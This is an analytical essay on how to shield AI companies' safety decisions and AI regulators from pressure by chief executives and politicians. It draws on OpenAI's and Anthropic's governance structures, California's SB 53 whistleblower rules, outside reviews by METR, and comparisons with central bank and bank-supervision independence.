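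The rules can also fail without anyone breaking them openly. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to a government relations job in 2007, after she had reportedly objected to some of its riskier deals. Her transfer resembles the reassignments at OpenAI and shows why it matters that the Basel Committee's wording covers "any other change" to the position.

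An AI company could adopt most of this now, without a new law:

| Change | What it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Board approval to appoint, remove or reassign the head of safety, or to close a safety team | A reorganisation that one executive decides alone |
| A public notice within, say, five working days of any such change | Outsiders learning about it weeks later from the press |
| A deadline for filling the post | A long vacancy |
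| Written reasons, sent to the board before release, whenever an executive overrules a safety recommendation | A decision that leaves no record |
| Three-year staggered terms for members of the safety committee | Replacing the whole committee within a year |

Longer, staggered terms would matter at OpenAI, where one-year terms let the chief executive replace the entire Safety Advisory Group in 12 months without dismissing anyone. With staggered three-year terms, only a third of the seats would open each year. Written reasons would be easy to add, because the company already records the group's recommendations and lets employees request a summary of them.

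All of this depends on the board being willing to stand up to the chief executive. AI companies also have no equivalent of a bank supervisor to ask why the officer left. A company could promise to explain such departures to CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute, but neither could enforce that promise.

### What California's whistleblower rules add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some safety staff even if their company's leaders turn against them. It covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train frontier models. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The report can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager above them or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The company can't punish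 them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

The ban on such contracts addresses a problem seen at OpenAI in 2024, when departing employees risked losing valuable shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

Suppose a head of safety writes to the chief executive that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and is fired days later. SB 53 can protect an internal report like this. If the former employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. The employee can ask a court for an order against the retaliation, and the company may have to pay the employee's legal fees. In this situation, the law gives the officer something close to protection from removal at will.

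Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous channel for reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell the company's officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person doesn't receive it. A concern can therefore reach the board even if the head of safety would rather ignore it.

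The act protects people who report a danger, but it doesn't protect the job or the team itself. It would not help a safety chief who loses the post over a general disagreement about how cautious to be, and it doesn't cover people who go to the press. It also does little against a reorganisation that affects a whole team, since the company can usually point to a business reason. This part of the act doesn't cover an engineer outside the safety teams who notices a danger, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected legal violations.

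### Can outside reviewers fill the gap?

An outside reviewer doesn't lose their job when a company reorganises, and can still disagree in public with a new head of safety. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two assessments of Anthropic that show how useful this independence can be. In one, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating.

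METR had access to internal data for the other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour, and because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

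Five days later, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met that threshold. It attributed this to what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

Anthropic also set limits on the review. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help others speed up their own AI development. That reason is plausible, and METR could at least tell readers about the redactions. But outsiders couldn't check the most important part of METR's reasoning, and new leaders at Anthropic could redact more or choose a friendlier reviewer.

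OpenAI has even more discretion over outside review. Under its Preparedness Framework, it brings in outside testers if it decides a release warrants them and suitable ones are available, and its Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent opinions but doesn't have to. A multi-year contract would make outside review harder to drop. It could guarantee the reviewer access to each major model, let the reviewer publish its conclusions and an account of what the company withheld, and require public notice if the company ends the arrangement early.

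## Can boards and trusts protect safety decisions from a company's chief executive?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had full legal authority to do so, yet four days later Altman was returning and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A board's legal powers matter little if it can't use them, and normally no other body in a company can overrule the chief executive.

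### How OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. Four of the six directors, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, voted to remove Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no examples.

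More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who regretted his vote, was among the signers. Many employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and could refuse to put in more money.

Microsoft made the employees' threat credible by offering to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology. If the board had stood by the dismissal, Altman would probably have continued his work at Microsoft with most of the same staff. The board would then have lost its company and had no say in his work there.

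The episode was not a clear test of a safety decision, because WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. The review also found that the directors had not warned important stakeholders or given Altman a chance to respond. A board that explained itself might have kept the support of more staff. A smaller step, such as delaying one model, might also have met less resistance, because employees could have accepted it without losing their leader or their share sale.

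### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After about a year of negotiation, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge, and in October 2025 both officials agreed not to object.

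The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, which is a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI made several commitments about safety:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
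- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the same information. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first chair under this rule.

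The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives more detail on who can change these arrangements.

| Part of the structure | Who can change it | California's role |
|---|---|---|
| The company's mission | The company, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice |
| The Foundation's right to appoint directors | The Foundation's board, by giving up its special shares or consenting to weaker rights | 21 days' notice of a change of control or a charter amendment |
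| The committee's authority | The Foundation's board | Advance notice, with no set number of days |
| The contract that gives the committee a say over the company | The Foundation and the company | A prompt copy of any important amendment |
| The memorandum | OpenAI and the attorney general together | Written consent |

Much therefore depends on the Foundation's board, which chooses its own members. When the new structure took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only the Foundation. If the Foundation had eight directors, two of whom served only the Foundation, and those two thought the company's board had ignored a serious risk, they would have to persuade at least three of the other six to act against a board they also sat on.

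The committee's power to halt a release is easier to use than the power to dismiss directors, because it doesn't require replacing anyone. But the memorandum sets no terms of office for the committee's members and no limits on removing them. The Foundation's board could replace Kolter with someone more accommodating, as long as the new chair stayed off the company's board. The committee is not publicly known to have halted any release that Altman wanted. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but its executives seem to have agreed with that decision.

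The Foundation also has a financial reason not to stop a release. It owned about a quarter of the company at the time of the restructuring and planned to give away $25 billion, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). A long delay to an important model could reduce the wealth that funds those grants.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

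Anthropic put the power to choose most of its directors outside the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of the arrangement, describes a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors. They serve one-year terms. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds that they can renew these terms without limit and must give a committee of Anthropic's board advance notice of new appointments.

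One-year terms are less of a weakness here than on OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, because trustees need approval from one another, not the chief executive, to continue. But of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained in October 2026. The others by then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a physicist; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed. One seat was empty (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

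The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, a power it gained in stages. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that its appointees first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

The majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's appointees, resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to a LessWrong user's description of the rules (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*), the charter then in force usually allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break a tie. In early October the seat was still empty. A single vacancy had given the chief executive the deciding vote on a divided board, without any change to the trust's powers. Zinner reports that one of the trust's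 four seats has an additional approval requirement, which could make a vacancy there harder to fill.

The trust can't halt a model itself. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they thought a release was too dangerous, they could advise against it and hope that their directors agreed. If the directors didn't, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could then overrule or dismiss Amodei, but all this would have to happen before the release date. Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the trust can't veto them.

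A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic described in 2023. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic said it included the provisions because the trust was an experiment and its design might contain mistakes. That is sensible, but Anthropic's account didn't give the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders opposed.

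### What the stock listing changed

Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors had previously elected one of those three. Amodei owns only about 2% of the company (Dina, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, 2026), so he and the other founders would have had far less say without this share.

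Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes on general matters, so they couldn't vote out directors over a cautious decision they disliked. Such a decision would still lower the share price, and with it the value of employees' own shares.

Anthropic's spending commitments may put more pressure on safety decisions than its shareholders do. It kept about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale, and it owes $70.7 billion under its contracts in the 12 months from the end of September. The new money would cover about 20 months of payments at that rate, without counting revenue, which gives the company some room to delay a model. But its commitments total about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it can't meet them without selling a great deal of AI.

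The listing also changed who might overrule the trust. Anthropic created a class of shares for employees other than the founders, with votes on only a few matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, a repeat of OpenAI's crisis could end the same way with less drama. For example, if the trust's four directors dismissed Amodei by four votes to three, employees could vote with the founders to overrule the trust, without having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's staff did.

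This has some advantages, because five trustees who answer to nobody could make a bad mistake, and employees know the models better than almost anyone. Employees might also side with the trust, particularly if the dispute was about safety. But most of them own shares and work for the chief executive, and in 2023 a workforce in the same position backed its chief executive almost unanimously.

If most of the founders can't agree how to vote their share, its votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the group that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could become the most powerful body in the company after the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects this, but thinks the trust is for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its appointees' careers give some support to that view. Besides Narasimhan,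 the appointees included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors.

### Company bodies beside a central bank board

The table compares the two companies' arrangements with the Fed's Board of Governors.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Fed's Board of Governors |
|---|---|---|---|
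| Term | None set in the undertakings | One year, renewable | 14 years, staggered |
| Who appoints | The Foundation's board | The sitting trustees, after notice to Anthropic's board | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Who can remove | The Foundation's board | The other trustees, at least by not renewing a term | The president, for cause and after a hearing |
| Funding | The Foundation, which owns part of the company and can use its staff and services free | No income from its share in Anthropic | The Fed's own earnings |
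| Who can rewrite the rules | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | The trustees with the board or shareholders, or a large supermajority without the trustees | Congress |

At the Fed, the people who appoint governors can't change the rules without passing a law. At OpenAI, the same board appoints the committee's members and defines the committee's powers, and most of that board may also run the company. Anthropic keeps its trustees further from management, but people inside the company may be able to overrule them. OpenAI's arrangement gives outsiders more opportunity to object, because a public official must be told about important changes.

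Choosing its own successors protects a body from the company's chief executive, but it also makes the body less accountable to the public than a central bank is. Voters can eventually change the Fed's board through the president and the Senate. They have no comparable influence over Anthropic's trustees or the Foundation's directors, even though their decisions may affect the public.

### Companies that a founder controls

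Several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitors have no such body. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, so directors who tried to dismiss him would probably lose their own seats. Meta funds an Oversight Board through a separate trust, but that board rules on social media posts, not AI models. Elon Musk similarly controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. In 2024 xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation.

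Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the shareholder votes. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly so that a single company would not control very powerful AI. Google ended those talks in 2021.

Founder control can help safety if the founder cares about it, because investors can't replace the chief executive over a costly delay. But the protection depends entirely on one person's views, as with Rogoff's conservative central banker. Founder control is common. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, which usually leaves most of the votes with a small group such as the founders.

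### Does a public promise make retreat harder?

Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's committee is known to have overruled a chief executive. A body can look strong for years because nobody has challenged it. Investors at both companies may also want changes. According to a legal paper that Fortune (2026) described before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. An expert told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made a stock market listing difficult.

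OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that legal commitments can still make a difference. Its founders set it up as a charity in 2015, which gave two state officials enough power a decade later to stop it from dropping nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The group still thought the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI could enforce its promise of computing power for the Superalignment team.

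The 21-day notice period prevents OpenAI from removing the Foundation's control quietly or within a few days. The attorney general can demand documents and hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes. However, the memorandum gives the attorney general no explicit veto over these changes. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court, with an uncertain outcome.

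Voters also elect the attorneys general of both states every four years, most recently in November 2026. McCallum's objection to contracts for central bankers applies here, because the memorandum moves the problem from OpenAI's board to a politician who must be willing to enforce it. A new attorney general inherits the memorandum but may not want to enforce it against a large local employer.

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's shows how a legal commitment can weaken over time. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the agreement created an independent board to protect the brand's social mission, and that board chose most of its own members. The arrangement lasted about 25 years and gave the board grounds to sue Unilever more than once. In December 2025 the brand's new owner, Magnum, introduced a nine-year limit on board service, which made the long-serving chair ineligible. Term limits are often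 good practice, so a change like this is harder to condemn than an open dismissal.

These promises therefore seem worth having, mainly because they make retreat slower and more visible. They work best where someone outside the company can go to court. A few more investors gained that ability when Anthropic listed its shares. Under Delaware law, investors with $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares can sue if its directors fail to balance profit with its public purpose. Before the listing, they would have needed 2% of the company. But courts give directors wide discretion over that balance, and shareholders are more likely to sue over lost money than over a risky model.

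### What could regulators make binding?

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it was a charity. They have no similar leverage over Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, so covering every large developer would require legislation.

Company law already has a useful precedent. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 led to a requirement that nearly every company listed in the United States have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires the company's outside auditor and can hire its own advisers, and the company has to pay for both. Even companies that a founder controls have to comply. Congress could require large AI developers to have a safety committee on the same model, with a few additions:

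- Members would serve staggered terms of several years, and the company would have to give a regulator written reasons for removing one early.
- The committee could delay a release for a fixed period, such as 30 days, without the chief executive's consent.
- It would see test results at the same time as the chief executive and could hire outside testers.
- If the full board overruled the committee, the company would have to publish that fact.

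A law could build on the board committees that six companies promised in the voluntary accord of September 2026. The Slaughter ruling probably wouldn't block such a law, because company directors don't exercise the president's power.

A controlling founder would still elect the directors who sit on the committee. The law could let other shareholders choose one of them, but those shareholders may care less about safety than the founder does. It might be better to let an outside body, such as a university or an engineering academy, choose that director, though companies would object to a director they didn't pick. A short delay would mainly give the board, the staff and regulators time to learn about the disagreement, but it wouldn't stop a determined chief executive.

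No regulator could easily prevent what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and few people would want the government to force researchers to stay. But Microsoft's offer was so damaging because Altman and his staff could have continued their work beyond the reach of OpenAI's board. If every large developer had to have a safety committee with the same powers, employees could still follow a dismissed chief executive elsewhere, but the models they built there would face a similar check.

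## Where does the comparison with central banks fail?

The case for an independent central bank depends on facts about money that may have no parallel in AI, most importantly that governments are tempted to break their own promises about inflation.

### Would governments break their promises about AI?

Suppose a new AI model would be worth 10 to a country, in some common unit. Without extra safety work, it would also carry an expected harm of 6. Safety work during training would cost 2 and cut the expected harm to 1.

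The government would like to announce that it will block any model built without this work. If the developer believes the threat, it does the work and the country gains 7 (10 − 1 − 2). But if the developer skips the work, the finished model is worth 4 to the country if released (10 − 6) and nothing if blocked, so the government allows the release. The developer can foresee this and skips the work, leaving the country with 4 instead of 7. This problem is called time inconsistency, and a regulator that always kept the promise would fix it.

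The government's temptation to break its promise depends on how it weighs the expected harm of releasing the model against the benefit. If the expected harm were 12, the government would block the model anyway, and its promise would need no protection. Before an election, however, it might count only half of that harm because the rest would come after the vote, and so release the model. International rivalry has a similar effect. If blocking the model would let a rival take the lead, and the government counted that as a loss of 5, it would release any model with an expected harm below 15. A government that relies on AI investment for economic growth would also put a higher value on each release.

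The example assumes that the government can only release the model or block it. If it can send the model back for repairs at a cost of 3, the country gains 6 (10 − 1 − 3), so its threat to do so is believable. The problem is therefore most serious for safeguards that developers can't easily add later, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

There are few clear cases so far. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to delay some of the AI Act's rules may be one, since the Commission had proposed the Act itself, under the same president. But it also had a practical reason to delay them, because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

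The American example fits less well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that President Biden's 2023 order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, and that this oversight disappeared when the government changed. That happened because Trump disagreed with Biden's promise, not because he broke one of his own.

This difference affects whether a law can help. In a model by Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, narrow mandates are credible if policymakers' bias comes from time inconsistency, but not if they simply have different preferences. This is probably because a government that worries it will be tempted to break a rule later has a reason to keep the rule in place, while a government that never wanted the rule does not.

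A protected regulator, like a company safety officer with a veto, might also be too cautious, because it would be blamed less for a delay than for a disaster. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that regulators' own biases can make them overreact to some dangers and neglect others. In the example, a regulator that weighted harm more than ten times as heavily as the public does would block even the safer model. A central bank can be too strict as well, but the resulting unemployment and low inflation soon show up in published statistics, while nobody publishes figures on the benefits of models that were never released.

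Deadlines can limit excessive caution. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a proposal that would require CAISI to test models before release but let developers release them if it missed the deadline. The requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time, so a new director could weaken it just by working slowly.

### An AI regulator would resemble a bank supervisor

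When the Fed raises interest rates, borrowers across the economy pay more. An AI regulator's work would be much more like supervising banks, because it would mostly make decisions about particular companies. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five companies at the frontier.

In *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, Skinner, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, argues that bank supervision doesn't merit the independence that monetary policy has. Skinner gives five differences between the two, most of which also apply to AI oversight.

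| Skinner's point about bank supervision | Does it apply to AI oversight? |
|---|---|
| Supervisors can order changes, impose penalties and ban people from the industry | Yes for a regulator with binding powers, no for one that only tests |
| The law doesn't define what makes a bank "safe and sound" | Yes, since no law says how much AI risk is acceptable |
| Standards often come from informal international bodies that Congress doesn't direct | Not yet, because no such body has comparable influence over AI |
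| Since 2008, supervision has followed each president's agenda | Yes, CAISI's mandate changed with the president |
| One governor leads the work | Yes, CAISI and AISI each have a single director |

Skinner concludes that the president should be able to remove the Fed's top supervisory officials over disagreements. Bamzai and Nielson (2024) similarly argue that Congress can make monetary policy independent, but some of the Fed's other work involves executive power. In June 2026 the Supreme Court left the Fed's structure alone but applied much the same reasoning to the Federal Trade Commission.

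History gives Skinner some support. For about 50 years before Congress created the Fed, a Treasury official under the president's control supervised national banks. Britain took bank supervision away from the Bank of England in the late 1990s, when it gave the Bank control of interest rates, but returned it after the 2008 financial crisis.

Even strong Fed chairs have had less freedom to regulate than to set interest rates. In 1985 Paul Volcker tried to restrain the boom in debt-financed company takeovers, and the White House forced him to weaken his proposal, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. The legal protection that had let him raise interest rates to painful levels did not prevent this. More recently, *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* (Seru, 2026) described senior Fed officials cutting supervisory staff and revising the guidance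 for examiners.

Skinner treats this political influence as a reason to make political control official, but it could also mean that supervisors need more protection. *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) describes a study of 98 countries from 1999 to 2019. Banks' bad-loan ratio was 0.4 percentage points lower for each additional point of supervisory independence on the study's index. Monetary policy independence had no such relationship with bad loans. Sowerbutts also cites evidence that governments loosen mortgage and consumer credit rules before elections, much as they are tempted to cut interest rates.

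This is the best reply to Skinner, though it comes from a Bank of England economist and shows only a correlation. The researchers also couldn't test whether independence prevents systemic crises, which more closely resemble an AI catastrophe.

Another reply is that the government can't avoid responsibility for the risk. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, argue that public officials can't give up control of the financial risk that banks leave behind. Governments insure bank deposits and often rescue banks. They don't guarantee AI companies this way, but the public would still suffer much of the harm from an AI catastrophe.

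In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts the resemblance to banking and recommends building on it. Supervisors would read internal documents, interview staff, observe meetings and use their judgement about when to step in. This suits a field where nobody can write good detailed rules in advance. Wills acknowledges that supervisors could act arbitrarily, defer too much to companies or use their powers too vigorously. The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can work.

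Such discretion makes the choice of leader matter more. A new head could go easier on every company without changing any rules. But a politician with a grudge against one company could also hurt it more through a supervisor than through an interest rate, which is a reason to protect the supervisor.

### No market punishes weaker AI oversight

The Turkish lira fell sharply after President Erdoğan dismissed the central bank governor, Naci Ağbal. People who lend to a government lose money if inflation rises, so they watch its central bank closely. OMFIF's *Building the bridge between authorities* (2026) points out that these investors judge a government's budget and its central bank's credibility together. An attack on the bank can therefore raise the government's borrowing costs within hours.

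A government that weakens AI oversight faces no similar penalty. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that no market continuously reprices the risk an AI lab creates. AI companies' share prices might even rise if oversight weakened, because the companies could release products sooner and their shareholders would bear only part of any harm. Insurers could price smaller harms, such as cyberattacks, but they couldn't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupted them.

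Market discipline has limits for central banks too. The fall in the lira, for example, didn't get Ağbal his job back. But central banks can also respond after things go wrong by lending banks as much money as they need. As Mehta says, no equivalent exists for a dangerous AI system that has spread. This difference makes protection beforehand more valuable for AI, though it also weakens the comparison with banking.

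Mehta's partial substitute for a market price is a published measure of how much damage a model could do:

score = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A and R measure the model's autonomy and reach on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. If C doubles and A rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the score triples. When scores across the leading labs rose quickly, the regulator would have to explain publicly whether it was tightening its requirements.

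Ignoring a number like this could embarrass a new head, but nobody would automatically lose money. Mehta also accepts the criticism that such measures are estimates built on estimates and could give false assurance.

### Who controls the secrets?

Central banks work mostly with public economic statistics, whereas AI testers may discover how to attack a power grid. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, but that tests of frontier AI soon will.

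In the United States, the executive branch decides who may see classified information. A president who couldn't dismiss the head of a testing body could still prevent them from doing much of their work by revoking their security clearance, and courts rarely overturn such decisions.

Independence doesn't necessarily make an official more open either. On 7 April 2026, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, privately briefed the heads of five major banks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic had decided not to release the model publicly because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The briefing may have been private for good reasons, but Powell's legal protection did not help outsiders judge the danger.

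Bank supervisors also keep secrets, since announcing that a bank is weak could cause a run on it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest separating AI findings into public ratings, results shared only with the company, and classified details. They want these categories defined before the first classified finding, because secrecy tends to expand when nobody has set its limits. The executive would still decide what to classify, although legislators with security clearances could check some of those decisions.

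Secrecy is also a reason for more independence. Mehta warns that a government could use a safety regulator to spy on companies' capabilities, demand backdoors in their models or punish companies it dislikes. A head who could refuse such orders without losing the job would be some protection. Mehta also proposes legal limits on how officials may use the information, and an expiry date on the regulator's powers so that the legislature has to renew them.

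### Long terms in a fast-changing field

An expert's view of which dangers matter most could be out of date long before a 14-year term ended. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities change in cycles of weeks to quarters, while credit booms and busts take years. Someone who began such a term in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would serve until the end of 2036.

People in secure jobs can change their minds. Kohn recalls that Volcker began targeting the money supply in 1979, then moved back towards targeting interest rates in 1982 because the link between money and inflation had weakened. Volcker could see this in the data, and his goal of stable prices hadn't changed. An AI regulator would have less data and might also have to change which dangers it was looking for. It could take advice from technical experts on short appointments, but its long-serving leaders would have to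 be willing to listen.

### Do people agree on the goal?

Most people want stable prices, even if they disagree about how much unemployment to accept to get them. People agree less about what AI oversight is for. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) says researchers at RAND and related institutions spent about 15 years developing the ideas behind nuclear governance, such as deterrence and second-strike capability. It finds no comparable set of ideas for AI.

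That may be slightly too pessimistic. Under both Biden and Trump, CAISI worked on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The disagreement is mostly about how much growth to give up for safety and which other harms to cover. Nguyen and colleagues think the public wouldn't trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. A narrow mandate is easier to agree on, but it leaves out much of what voters care about.

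### Which powers pass Tucker's tests?

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has proposed general tests for when a democracy should give power to an independent agency. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) argues that most of government has trouble making credible promises, so that problem alone can't justify independence. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), he explains that expertise can't justify it either, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians.

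Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Paul Tucker's seven conditions, and an agency has to meet all of them. The table roughly applies them to four things an AI regulator might do.

| Condition | Testing and publishing | Setting standards | Licensing models | Emergency halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law can specify the goal | Yes, as a list of tests | Partly | Not yet | Yes, for a narrow set of dangers |
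| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Mostly | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Politicians struggle to commit to a settled policy | Yes, they may hide bad results | Yes | Yes | Yes, they may wait too long |
| The tools should work, and outside experts exist | Partly | Partly | Doubtful | Only if the developer can still switch the model off |
| The agency makes no big choices about values, distribution or political power | Mostly | Some such choices | Many such choices | Big choices, but brief ones |
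| The legislature can oversee the work | Yes, if it can see secret results | Yes | With difficulty | Mostly afterwards |
| Professional esteem keeps officials to the goal | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Of an AI oversight body's tasks, testing comes closest to qualifying for independence. It also needs less justification, because a body that only publishes findings doesn't give anyone orders. Publishing findings is close to the public advice that Tucker recommends as an alternative to independent power.

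Setting standards could be left to an independent regulator if the legislature decided how much risk was acceptable and the regulator only worked out how to measure it. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, says that elected politicians should normally be involved in writing binding rules, or at least oversee it. He adds that committing to something vague is "hardly commitment at all". A specific objective also limits how much politicians can change policy through their choice of the regulator's head, which largely determines policy when the objective is vague.

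The comparison fails for licensing, at least for now. A licensing regulator would decide which companies could sell their products and how much growth society should give up for safety. Tucker would also forbid independent agencies from imposing ruinous fines, and refusing to license a model that cost billions could be just as ruinous. However, he accepts that the need for fair decisions in individual cases can justify independence. Politicians could therefore write the licensing criteria and leave protected officials to apply them to each company.

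Tucker's rules would require a law to settle in advance who decides what in an emergency halt, and would require elected politicians to approve any extension of the regulator's powers. For example, a regulator could stop a model for 14 days on specified evidence, after which a minister would have to extend the halt publicly or let it end. This would guard against both a slow government and an overcautious regulator, but a halt couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded.

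The condition about esteem is a problem for all four activities. Tucker expects independent officials to keep to their mandate because they value their peers' respect more than popularity or their next job. In AI, many of those peers work for the companies the officials supervise, and the officials' next jobs may be at those companies too.

### The democratic objection

Voters can't remove a regulator with a long, protected term the way they can remove a government that handles AI badly. Tucker thinks courts don't solve this, because they can stop officials from breaking the law but don't give voters a say in how officials use their legal powers. He thinks this lack of a say matters most after a failure, when people who can't vote out their leaders may lose faith in the system of government.

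Downey (2025), a political theorist at Cambridge, rejects the usual case for independence, even for central banks. The Fed is accountable to Congress, which sets its mandate, but legislators can't actively steer its policy. Downey asks why, if legislators are too ignorant or frivolous to control interest rates, we trust them to declare war, raise taxes and send people to prison. She also finds the historical evidence for independence mixed, and suspects that economic stability leads to independent central banks more than the reverse.

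The democratic objection to independent central banks is at least as strong for AI regulators. Decisions about frontier models could affect employment, military power and which companies become rich. A protected regulator might delay a model that would have sped up medical research, or allow one that put many people out of work. The public would have to live with either decision without having chosen the people who made it. Democracies also learn by trying policies and replacing them, and long terms for regulators slow this down.

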